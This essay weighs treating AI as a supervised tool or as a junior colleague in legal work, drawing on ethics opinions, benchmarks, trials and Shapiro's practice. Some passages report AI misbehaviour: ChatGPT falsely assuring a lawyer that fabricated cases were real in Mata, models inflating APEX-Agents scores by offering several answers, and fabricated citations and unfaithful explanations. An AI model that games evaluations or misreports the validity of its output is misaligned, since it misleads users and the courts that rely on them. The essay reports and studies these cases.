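# Supervised Tool or Junior Professional: How Much Autonomy to Give AI in Professional Work

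## The two views and what they disagree about

Lawyers, doctors, accountants and software engineers now give a good deal of their work to AI systems, but they disagree about how to regard these systems. Some treat the system as a tool, closer to a calculator than to a colleague, and hold that its output is the work of the person who used it. Others treat it more like a trainee, checking its work and giving it larger assignments as it does well. The disagreement matters in practice because somebody usually has to sign professional work, and the signer has to decide how much of it to read first.

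The systems are mostly language models ("the model" for short). Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text, after which it can write, summarise, code and answer questions. It produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. The D.C. Bar's *Attorneys' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Client Matters*, a 2024 ethics opinion for lawyers in Washington, explains how this affects legal research. A model needs only the format of a case citation (two party names, a volume number, a page, a court and a year) to produce something that looks like one, even if the case does not exist. A reference to a source that does not exist is a fabricated citation, which many people call a hallucination. The D.C. Bar was writing about the products of 2023 and expected some of its worries to lapse as products improved. Many products now connect the model to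 a live search.

An AI agent is a language model with access to other software, which lets it carry out a task in many steps rather than only return text. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, describes agents as tools that work in a loop until they reach a goal. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented but realistic accounts-payable agent named Heath Ledger. When an invoice arrives, the agent extracts the vendor, amount and due date, matches them to a purchase order and drafts a memo on any discrepancy. A chatbot could do much of that if someone pasted in the right documents. But Heath Ledger also sends the memo to whoever holds the budget, asks the submitter for missing paperwork and schedules the invoice for the next payment run, all without anyone's involvement. Only releasing the money requires a manager's sign-off, the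 act by which a named person adopts work as their own and becomes answerable for it.

A careful reader can stop a bad draft before anyone uses it, but an action, such as sending an email or queuing an invoice, takes effect at once. Someone who works with an agent therefore has to decide beforehand which steps it may take without review. Autonomy is how much a system does or decides before a person must approve. It varies with the length of the task, the actions available to the system, and how often someone checks its work. Heath Ledger, for example, can process invoices unattended all month but cannot pay anyone.

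A litigator must oppose a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to throw out her client's case at the start. She needs a research memo, for her own use, on how courts have treated the disputed point, and a brief that cites 60 authorities and will go to the judge over her signature. Any of the cited cases may not exist, may not support the sentence that cites it, or may have been overruled by a later court. She could ask a model for text and paste what she likes into her own document. Or she could give an agent the whole assignment: search the database, write the memo and the brief, save both to the client's file and, if she allowed it, even submit the brief to the court.

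### Instrument or junior

On the tool view, the litigator is the author of that brief, whatever produced the first draft. The best argument for this is that nobody else can answer for the work. Even a model that was much better at research would have no licence to lose. As Wiles and colleagues point out, an employer can reward, retrain, sanction or reassign a person but can do none of this to a model in the ordinary sense. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, told firms in its *Risk Outlook report* (2023) that they cannot delegate accountability to an IT team or an outside provider, and that they should not trust an AI system to judge its own accuracy. If the user is responsible in any case, language that suggests a second author can only mislead. O'Donnell dismisses talk of AI employees as a branding exercise that makes the tool no fitter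 for the job.

The junior view starts from the experience of getting useful work out of these systems. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gave an early and influential version in *On-boarding your AI Intern*, a May 2023 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing. He argued that people do better to think of AI as a person, "even though it isn't", than as software. A manager has to discover a new worker's strengths and weaknesses, provide context and send work back with corrections. Mollick thought it took at least five to ten hours of real use to find out what the "intern" could do. He also distinguished delegated tasks, where the user reviews the result, from automated tasks, which nobody checks. He expected automated tasks to remain a very small category for the time being.

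*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) applies the idea to whole organisations, recommending that they give agents defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, and keep people responsible for oversight and risk. Professions have always used work by people who are not yet reliable, and they have routines for making it sound. A partner who assigns an associate a memo explains the problem, reads the result, asks about the weak points and remembers next time how it went. In its strongest form, the junior view claims that much of this routine carries over to a model. It does not require anyone to believe that the model is a person or that its work is reliable. Zack Shapiro, a lawyer at a small American firm, did something similar with instruction files that encode his preferred formats and his judgment, as Artificial Lawyer's *Lawyer Uses Claude Skills, Legal World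 Loses It…* (2026) recounts.

Each view bundles together three claims that people seldom argue for separately.

| | Tool view | Junior view |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is like | An instrument with limits that the user must know | A capable but uneven worker that one can brief and correct |
| Who is responsible | The user, as author | The user, as supervisor |
| How closely to check | Every output, as one's own work | As closely as the assignment and past performance warrant |

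Neither side holds that the model should be responsible for the brief. They disagree about whether the human answers for it as an author, responsible for every line, or as a supervisor, responsible for overseeing the work. A supervisor may feel that a mistake in the draft is somebody else's. That feeling has some basis when a human associate wrote the draft, but none when a model did. Wiles and colleagues call the result an "accountability wedge", a gap between the party people perceive as responsible and the party they can actually hold responsible. One manager they interviewed said of an AI mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

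### How the claims come apart

A person can accept one cell of the table without accepting the rest of its column. The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024), for example, draws on both views. Florida's conduct rule on nonlawyer assistants, such as paralegals, defines an assistant as "a person", so it does not cover a model. The bar nevertheless found many of the rule's standards a useful guide, and compared the risks of relying on AI to those of relying on "inexperienced or overconfident" assistants. This fits the junior view. But the bar also required lawyers to verify the accuracy and sufficiency of *all* research the AI performs, and barred them from delegating anything that calls for their personal judgment, such as negotiating claims. A Florida litigator may brief the model exactly as she would an associate, but she must still check all 60 citations.

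The opposite combination, a tool that nobody checks, produced the best-known failure in the field. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York, a lawyer filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had fabricated. When his opponents and the court could not find them, he asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. He testified that he had taken it for "a super search engine". The D.C. Bar treats the episode as a misunderstanding of the technology, which seems right. The lawyer did regard ChatGPT as a tool, but he thought it was one that returns only documents that exist. People check some tools and believe others, so calling AI a tool does little to settle how much of its output people should read.

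The language of delegation does not settle the question either, since two legal software vendors both describe AI as a subordinate but give lawyers very different advice about checking its work. Casetext launched CoCounsel, a legal assistant, in March 2023. Its advertising, as quoted by COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, invited lawyers to "delegate substantive work" to it and "trust the results". *Meet Generative AI, Your New Summer Associate* (Turk, 2024), written for the other vendor, tells lawyers never to fully believe their new associate and to supervise it constantly.

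### Where the comparisons came from

The comparison with a junior reached lawyers within a month of ChatGPT's release. On 16 December 2022, about two weeks after the release, Mollick told NPR (2022) that the best way to think of ChatGPT was as an "omniscient, eager-to-please intern who sometimes lies to you". Twelve days later, the University of Wisconsin law library repeated the line in WisBlawg's *ChatGPT Chatbot Can Write Anything from Student Essays to Legal Briefs* (2022). The D.C. Bar later quoted the line in its ethics opinion.

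Regulators took up the idea in late 2023. A Solicitors Regulation Authority document passed on one firm's suggestion that lawyers think of AI systems as "bright teenagers, eager to help", who do not quite grasp the limits of their knowledge. Legal Futures' *SRA* report on the document quotes the regulator's chief executive, Paul Philip, as saying that solicitors should oversee AI just as they supervise "a more junior employee". In the same month, a Florida Bar committee took up the question of whether lawyers must supervise AI by the standard for nonlawyer assistants, and the *Daily Journal* covered California's new guidance under the headline *Attorneys tasked with supervising "non-human, non-lawyer" assistant* (2023).

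The phrase "first-year associate" itself appears in commentary on *Mata*. In Esquire Solutions' *What Lawyers Need to Know About Generative AI*, Rich, an adjunct professor of legal ethics at New York University, remarks that the case would have ended the same way had a first-year associate made up the citations. She was arguing that the existing rules were adequate, not rating the model's ability. The regulators mostly weren't rating it either; they wanted to know how far the existing duty of supervision extended. Turk summarizes the bar guidance as treating AI "like it's your employee", which is looser than what Florida wrote. The American Bar Association used the word "tools" in the title of its July 2024 opinion.

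Mollick has since stopped comparing AI to an intern. In a passage that Willison (2024) reposted, he wrote that recent models were probably much better than any intern a reader would hire, "but also weirder", and that the analogy led people to use them too narrowly. He proposed comparing them instead to a patient new coworker who forgets everything between conversations.

In companies, by contrast, the employee language came largely from firms with software to sell. Lattice, which makes personnel software, announced in July 2024 that it would let customers onboard AI bots, place them on the organisation chart and manage their performance. It dropped the plan within days after an outcry from people in human resources and technology, according to SHRM, the human-resources association. Other companies later used similar language. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in January 2025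 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, according to HR Grapevine (2025). The bank BNY Mellon spoke of "digital employees" on its payments team and Amazon of "intelligent teammates". By February 2026 OpenAI (2026) was offering a platform on which companies could "hire AI coworkers", each with its own identity and permissions, and improve their work through feedback.

The best figures on how far this has gone come from Wiles and colleagues' survey of 1,261 human-resources and finance managers. In the survey, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. The managers were recruited through a professional expert network, and the practice was most common in large firms and in technology and finance, so the share among all employers may well be lower.

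*Harvard Business Review* has published advice on both sides. Two months after Fuller's article, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) warned against framing AI agents as employees, citing an experiment in which this framing was associated with weaker error-catching. The two articles conflict less than their titles suggest. Fuller recommends management practices, while Kropp and colleagues object to a label, so a firm could adopt the practices without calling its AI agents employees.

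### Tool and teammate in three technology companies

In *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies for about an hour each. They asked about specific occasions when someone had used, restricted or set aside a model, and who had answered for the outcome, without bringing up the terms "tool" or "teammate". They arrived at the distinction between the two while coding the transcripts, and refined it in second interviews with 15 of the participants.

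When participants found a use of a model acceptable, they mostly described the model as a tool. People still made the decisions, reviewed the output at set points, could say who owned the result, and attributed errors to the tool's limits or to misuse. "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision," one software engineer said. When the model seemed more like a teammate that contributed to the reasoning, participants found it harder to say who owned a mistake or to set up a review that anyone could enforce. Some teams could not resolve this, so they delayed or dropped systems they thought were technically capable. Others narrowed the task or added review steps until the model's role was clear. Participants did like the teammate framing for brainstorming and early design, where the output is provisional and a person still makes the final judgment.

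The study is good evidence of how people like its participants reason, but weaker evidence that calling AI a "tool" leads to good governance. Participants may have used the word because the lines of responsibility were already clear. The study also did not measure errors, and its interviewees design and build software in large companies rather than sign briefs or audit reports. Participants were troubled by the shared or ambiguous agency of an AI teammate, but a junior's position is clearer, since an associate works under a named lawyer who decides what goes into the brief. The interviews therefore give reason not to leave a model's standing unclear, but they are much less relevant to a model that works on assignments under a supervisor.

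## The case for delegating work to a model as to a junior

The argument for giving a model whole assignments begins with a change in the products. The lawyer in *Mata* asked a chatbot questions and used the answers. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift since then towards agents that search databases of cases and statutes, keep earlier results in memory and check their own drafts for contradictions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells legal teams to use its Chat mode for questions and its Cowork mode for "delegating a project to Claude and reviewing the result". One of its examples is a review of every contract in a data room, the documents a company opens to a prospective buyer. Cowork may run for hours before a lawyer looks at the output.

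A lawyer who gives the model what she would give an associate (the facts, the client's aims, the form the answer should take) should get a better draft than one who types a single line. If she then reads every intermediate search and note, she loses much of the time she saved, so she is better off reviewing the finished draft. The draft will contain mistakes, but so do the drafts of associates, and partners still delegate to them. On this argument, fallibility alone is no reason to withhold work from a model, and the decision should depend on whether an hour of briefing, reviewing and correcting produces more good work with a model than the same hour would produce otherwise.

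The human work in that comparison is often worse than people assume. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt-collection cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted default judgment because the defendant never responded. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each case. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment. The attorneys reviewing these cases were short of time, as supervising partners often are.

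### How Zack Shapiro's firm works

The best-known example of this way of working is Raines LLP, which consists of Zack Shapiro and one associate. On Block & Order's *The 10x Lawyer* (2026), a podcast by two practising lawyers, Shapiro said the firm does general corporate work for startups, venture deals and regulatory advice. It has over 200 clients, according to More Than Lawyer's *How To Create a Claude-Native AI Law Firm with Zack Shapiro* (2026). Artificial Lawyer reports that his essay *The Claude-Native Law Firm* had more than 7 million views within days. Law Bytes, a Canadian podcast that interviewed him, lists two companion essays, *The 10X Lawyer* and *The Judgment Premium*.

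Shapiro's briefs to the model average about 2,000 words. He types or dictates them without regard to grammar and deliberately repeats what matters most. gu-log's *Claude Native Law Firm* (2026), a retelling of the first essay, contrasts the instruction "review this contract" with one of his, which covers much the same things a partner would tell an associate. His instruction identifies the client as the vendor in a services agreement and mentions that the vendor has little leverage and wants to close. It also names the provisions that should be there and asks for a list of issues ranked by severity, with replacement wording for the serious ones.

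He does not repeat all of this every time, because part of it is in his instruction files, called skills, which Claude loads for a particular kind of work. To create them, he gave Claude the manual on writing skills and months of their conversations, then asked which skills would help him most. He ended up with six, covering contract review, tracked-changes editing, contract drafting, client communication, legal research and policy drafting. When a job goes unexpectedly well or badly, he stops, has Claude analyse why, and changes the file. An associate would remember the partner's corrections, whereas Claude gets some of them from the file.

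gu-log recounts what happens when the other side returns a 40-page contract covered in edits. Claude sorts the edits by severity, points out where they shift risk and which standard provisions are missing, and proposes counter-language. Shapiro then decides. Where Claude offers three versions of a disputed clause, he picks the one that suits the deal and the relationship between the parties. Claude enters the changes in the Word file under his name and drafts the covering email. The whole job takes under an hour, and he spends half of it thinking.

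For legal research, the skill makes Claude review its own memo before delivering it, confirm that each authority supports the sentence that cites it, and flag anything doubtful. This may well remove errors, but a lawyer who relied on this review alone would be trusting the model to judge its own accuracy, which the Solicitors Regulation Authority warned firms against.

Slaw's *The AI Future of Law Is Already Here* reports Shapiro's claims that a contract draft that used to take him four or five hours now takes minutes, and that a sufficiently detailed prompt often produces work comparable to that of a mid-level or senior associate. But he said on Block & Order that people will still choose between alternatives when no answer is obvious, and will still bear the responsibility. He therefore follows the junior view in assigning work to the model, and signs the result himself, as the tool view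 requires.

Much of the reaction concerned which software to buy, since Shapiro had dismissed specialised legal products as "wrappers" around the same models. Artificial Lawyer answered that any lawyer could now write such files, and that they extend the specialised products without replacing them. Moish Peltz, one of the podcast's hosts, has to equip more than 100 people and wanted a vendor who answers the phone. Noah Waisberg's reply, Zuva's *The Claude-Native Law Firm*, is more relevant to delegation. Waisberg, who has built legal AI software since 2011 and admits his interest, argues that a general model gets a lawyer about 80% of the way very fast, but that clients hire large firms for cases where 80% is not nearly enough. He adds that a growing set of skills turns into software without the usual testing. Shapiro's routine for improving his skill files has this weakness, because he can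 correct a file only after he notices that something went wrong.

He had also used the agentic version of Claude only since late December 2025 or January 2026, and the essay was out by the beginning of March. Some mistakes might not have surfaced by then, because a badly drafted indemnity may do no harm until the parties have a dispute, which can take years. The figures for time and quality are his own estimates, he was considering whether to sell something similar to large firms, and he noted the "huge selection bias" in who writes to him. His account shows that a lawyer with ten years' experience can run a practice this way, but not how often others would fail, since lawyers who tried and gave up seldom write widely read essays about it.

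### A senior lawyer who prefers the model

In Artificial Lawyer's *‘I’d Rather Use AI Than Give Work To A Junior Lawyer’*, a senior lawyer at a firm that uses a legal AI platform told the editor that they preferred the software to another junior associate. The firm had offered to hire one because the team was overloaded. On one arduous task, an associate had done their best, but the lawyer still spent a long time reworking the result. The AI made mistakes too, but a better prompt produced a corrected version almost at once.

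The lawyer also disliked telling young colleagues that their work was not good enough, and worried about seeming too harsh. That is a reason, unrelated to the client's interests, to prefer a model even if its drafts are no better. The rest of the argument depends on an impression that the model makes about as many mistakes as the associate. Tests of models on professional assignments give some idea of whether that is plausible.

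### Tests built from real assignments

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. Experts say whether they prefer the model's finished product or a professional's. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance commissions, mostly in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. It includes 240 projects, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*).

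Two other tests involve legal work. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks set in 33 simulated workplaces, each with its own files and software. In a sample task from Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*, the agent reads a claim summary, a ship survey and the relevant law, calculates the maximum liability of each of two companies for an oil spill, and writes a memo. It must get both figures exactly right and conclude that they are equal.

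The legal software company Harvey built the Legal Agent Benchmark, whose private portion has 120 tasks. In one of its public examples, the agent reviews the contracts in a data room for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and writes a report for the deal team. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run their own versions, *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* and *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026).

| Test | Who grades | What counts as a pass | Best result |
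|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in the occupation | At least as good as the professional's work | About 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | At least as good as the paid professional's work | 15.8% |
| APEX-Agents 1.1, all three fields | An AI judge, using experts' criteria | Every criterion met at the first attempt | 68.6% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, Artificial Analysis | Three AI judges | Every criterion met and no seriously misleading false statement | 20.8% |
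| Legal Agent Benchmark, Vals AI | Two AI judges | Every criterion met | 27.1% |

Scores have risen quickly. On the corporate law tasks of APEX-Agents, the best model scored 25.9% in January 2026. The best score was 40.9% by June, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since reached 73.4%. Between the last two results, Mercor, the company behind the test, changed the software in which the agents run, so some of that rise may come from the change. On the Remote Labor Index, the best rate went from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year. A lawyer who decided whether to delegate based on what models could do at the start of 2026 would be relying on badly outdated information.

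Models score low on Harvey's test even though they get most of each assignment right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which leads the Vals version, meets 96.3% of the individual criteria but fully completes only 27.1% of the tasks. The gap arises mostly because small failure rates add up across many requirements. If an assignment had 35 independent requirements and a model met each of them 96.3% of the time, it would meet all 35 only about 27% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the effect is similar. A draft that meets 96% of the requirements can be very useful to a supervisor, but she still has to find out which ones it missed, and nearly three drafts out of four will miss at least one.

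Some missed requirements matter much more than others. The Artificial Analysis version shows this by counting material hallucinations, which are false statements that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest rate among the leading models, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4% and averaged 0.03. A firm that chose between the two by the share of criteria met would pick the model whose memos are far more likely to mislead.

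A model that completes a task once may fail when given it again, which makes it harder to supervise. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. Sometimes a model searched the firm's messages for a missing detail on one run but not on the next. Bennett and colleagues also found that models had been raising their scores by offering several answers where the files supported only one, a practice the revised test does not reward.

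Their results offer some support for Shapiro's long briefs. The new tasks put some of the required conventions in emails and spreadsheets instead of the instructions, as happens in offices. Searching those messages improved results by 24 percentage points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 30 for the Chinese model Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 searched on only about 15% of its runs. A lawyer who puts the conventions in the brief does not have to rely on the model to search for them. This evidence is indirect, since nobody varied the length of the brief.

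Both versions of Harvey's test use AI judges, which can be too lenient. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.25%, partly because it could not properly inspect 3D models and other design files. Checking whether a memo states a given dollar figure is easier, so the legal scores are probably less inflated, though they may still be too high. The Center also found that results improved when a separate critic agent reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for revision. This supports using a self-review step like Shapiro's, provided that a person still does the final check.

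The Remote Labor Index also found that models did not succeed less often on work that had taken professionals longer, which matters to anyone who plans to start a model on short assignments and move to longer ones. The models easily did some work that took people hours, but they could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. Legal work may be different, but a partner should not assume that an assignment is safe to give a model just because an associate could finish it quickly.

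These test results don't measure how a model performs in a real matter, where a client may change her mind or forget to mention a side letter. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index and concluded that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that a model can do a whole job. The results support delegation with a proper review much more than delegation with a quick look. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) similarly concluded that lawyers could not yet rely on agents with only "the lightest of quality checks".

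The leaderboards for Harvey's test also leave out human lawyers, so they don't show whether a model is as good as an associate. Earlier studies did compare AI with lawyers. In the first Vals report, of February 2025, lawyers still beat the AI products at redlining (marking up a contract with edits) and at research in company filings, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. The AI products did better on easy cases and worse on complex ones. By October of that year, three legal products and ChatGPT were more accurate than the lawyers on 200 questions of American legal research in Vals AI's *VLAIR*, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that some of the best-known vendors stayed out, and at least one took part and then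 withheld its results. Such selection would make the AI results look better overall, but it can't explain why ordinary ChatGPT did about as well as the legal products.

### Trials of lawyers working with AI

A randomised trial can show whether a person with a model does better work than a similar person without one, which a benchmark can't. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first such trial in law, using GPT-4. About 60 law students each completed four tasks: a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a client memo, as listed in Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. Graders did not know who had used the model. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly, with the weakest students gaining most.

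Daniel Schwarcz and other colleagues then tested newer systems with 127 upper-level law students in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (BABL AI, *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*, 2025). They compared students who used Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources before it answers, with students who used OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and students who used no AI. This time both systems significantly improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 38% to 140% on five of the six tasks (AI World, 2026). Students with Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students with no AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new hallucinations.

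In a trial published in April 2026, Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues had about 100 students write a memo that derived a legal rule from five sources. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, reports that students with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote better memos and finished sooner. Later, all the students had 20 minutes to revise a second memo with the model, and many of the memos got slightly worse. The researchers advise against turning to AI when rushed or tired. This fits the view of the model as a junior fairly well, since an associate who is handed a finished memo 20 minutes before the deadline can't help much either.

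The default-judgment study shows how a model can help when its designers make its work easy to check. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that assesses each legal requirement and links its recommendation to highlighted passages in the case file. Of 66 law students, some used the assistant and the others worked unaided. Those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. This weakens the claim that checking a model's work closely cancels the benefit of using it, because these students had the evidence for every point in front of them and still saved about a quarter of their time. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, with 206 students, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

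When the evidence is harder to reach, checking can take more time than delegation saves. *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership), by one of the *AI-Powered Lawyering* researchers, reports that correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers, but argues that the balance is now turning in AI's favour. In a 2025 study of contract drafting, 35% of respondents named easier verification as the change most likely to increase their use of AI, while 21% named accuracy (LawSites, *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study*, 2025).

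These trials support giving lawyers models to work with, but they do not test the junior view directly. The participants were students who worked on the documents themselves. The senior lawyer was comparing supervising an associate with supervising an agent, and nobody has randomly assigned partners to one or the other and compared the results. The models were also older than the ones lawyers have now, so the trials probably understate how good a draft can be today. They provide much less evidence on whether a busy partner would catch the draft's mistakes.

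### Contracts, litigation and the rare bad error

The columnist in Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, admired Shapiro's methods but doubted that they would suit other kinds of practice. The examples Shapiro gave on Law Bytes from his own practice were contracts and opinion letters. The columnist works in criminal law, where lawyers receive whole hard drives of evidence that they may not be free to upload. Lawyers who spend their days negotiating or in court also have less drafting to delegate. He argues that lawyers should write court submissions themselves, even when they have confirmed the law. But he also describes an employment litigator in British Columbia who saves many hours on document review, demand letters and settlements, which suggests that delegation can also help some litigators.

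On the Vals version of Harvey's test, Gemini 4 Argon did almost equally well in corporate deals and litigation, meeting 97.3% and 96.2% of the criteria. But Vals runs the test without internet access, so the agents work from the files they receive. Contract work is often like that, because most of what the lawyer needs is in the documents, whereas a brief depends on authorities outside the file. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies, and found problems in 66% of the answers. Some answers missed the legal context, and others were incomplete or hallucinated. The study used models well behind today's, and the office had supplied only a small set of briefs, so the figure is a poor guide to current error rates. The study is more useful for showing the kinds of errors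 that occur when the supplied documents don't include the right authority.

A similar problem arises in contract work. Kyle Lawrence, the other host of Block & Order, handles mergers and acquisitions and said that finding the assignment clauses in 200 documents used to take a couple of days and now takes two minutes. But if the model finds 199 of 200 clauses, the one it misses may be the one that lets the target's largest supplier end its contract after the sale, and the lawyer won't discover the omission by reading the model's list. Waisberg makes this point about large deals, where one missed restriction can cost millions, and it applies to human juniors as well. Because the model is so much faster, the lawyer could use some of the saved time to search again by another method.

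The litigator with the motion to dismiss can reasonably delegate her research memo to an agent, because she will read it before she relies on it and can open the cases it cites. Delegating the brief is riskier, even to a model with excellent average accuracy. If each of its 60 citations had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the brief would have a 45% chance of reaching the judge with at least one wrong citation.

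## How a model differs from a junior colleague and from an ordinary tool

A partner who receives a brief with 60 citations from an associate rarely checks them all with equal care. She knows what a rushed draft looks like and which mistakes beginners make, and she remembers how this associate's last brief turned out. If something puzzles her, she can ask how he reached his conclusion. She also expects him to come to her when he is stuck and to remember her corrections, if only because his career depends on it. She uses all this to decide which parts of the brief to check most closely.

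Slaw's *Deceptive Dynamics of Generative AI*, a column on the advice to treat AI as a "first-year associate", argues that the instincts lawyers use to supervise junior colleagues can mislead them when they check a model's work. The column grants that the comparison encourages caution, but a model's output can be fabricated, fluent, fickle and fragile, and its explanations can be unfaithful. Supervisors do not expect these failings from people, at least not in the same form. The column offers no measurements of its own, and tests from 2025 and 2026 support some of its points much better than others.

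### Invented cases and polished mistakes

An inexperienced associate may misread or miss a case but hardly ever invents one. The best-known error rates for models are now out of date. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which hallucination rates on questions about federal cases ran from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in another early study, commercial research tools, which retrieve documents before they answer, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

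More recent figures for invented citations are far lower, but they have not fallen steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 citations that resulted. About 25% were false for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. At the GPT-5.1 rate, the litigator's 60 citations would include about four false ones. Stronger models have appeared since, and a product that looks up every citation in a database can catch most of these errors.

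A quick lookup can still miss some citation errors. One citation in the experiment gave *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* a volume and page number that exist, but the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Liu and colleagues counted this as a hallucination. They did not count real, correctly named cases cited for something the court never said. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had found this second problem in the AI features of Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases. The defender explained that someone who asks whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might be told that the state's courts are split and that one court accepts the defence under certain conditions. The answer cites a real case that does not say this.

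That answer would pass any check on whether the case exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes judging each legal claim by whether the cited authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and at that stage of the proceedings. By this standard, a model can hallucinate often without inventing any cases.

Models are not necessarily worse at research than people. In Vals AI's October 2025 research test, the AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a vendor's press release on Business Wire. The test did not cover the Westlaw and Lexis tools that the public defender described.

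A supervisor also needs to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and the Slaw column argues convincingly that a model's fluency makes this harder. Careful grammar and formatting in an associate's memo show at least that the associate did not rush it, but a model's memo is just as polished when the law in it is wrong. The column adds that people tend to trust text more when it is easy to read. In the Missouri example, nothing on the page would make a partner suspicious, so she would have to open the case to check it.

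Comparing a model to a first-year associate is safer for company bylaws than for a research memo, because an experienced lawyer can judge most of the bylaws by reading them, while the memo's accuracy depends on outside sources. Boston College (2025) describes two Cornell law professors who spent a semester using AI in clinics that advise businesses. They found that AI drafts of documents such as bylaws needed the same level of review as a junior associate's first draft, though starting from a good precedent was more efficient.

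The first-year comparison is also safer than what some lawyers do now, because a lawyer who took it seriously would at least expect mistakes. National Magazine's *Do not delegate the thinking* blames the lawyer who treats AI output like a memo from a trusted *senior* associate and files it if it sounds right.

### Errors in unexpected places

Partners know roughly what a first-year associate will find hard, but the Slaw column calls models fickle because they can fail at simple tasks and succeed at difficult ones. Another public defender asked ChatGPT to point to a provision of Washington State's code, which a first-year associate could have looked up in a minute, and it first gave the wrong one. But when Demir gave models only a case's citation, without the passage that cited it, the strongest picked the court's holding from five options about three times in four, which few lawyers could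 do for thousands of cases.

In the Vals results, the AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, and by a wide margin when they did, but the lawyers received fewer zeros. The lawyers' weaker answers were more often correct but incomplete. Some of the products' zeros may reflect technical faults, since two products occasionally returned nothing. Even so, a partner used to human researchers may expect a poor answer to contain something usable, which is less likely with a model.

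A model seems fickle partly because it is unfamiliar, as the column concedes, and a lawyer who works with one model for months can learn many of its weak spots. In the Vals test, for example, questions involving more than one jurisdiction lowered most scores considerably, but not ChatGPT's. A firm could find such patterns by testing models on its own typical assignments.

### Whether a track record carries over

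An associate who has reviewed ten leases correctly will probably review the eleventh correctly too. The column argues that this inference is weaker for a model because a model can produce different output from the same prompt and can fail at something it has done well before, which the column calls fragility.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates two things a supervisor might mean by consistency. An agent has outcome consistency if it always succeeds or always fails when it repeats a task, and trajectory consistency if it takes similar steps each time. A partner cares mostly about outcomes, but varying steps make the work harder to audit.

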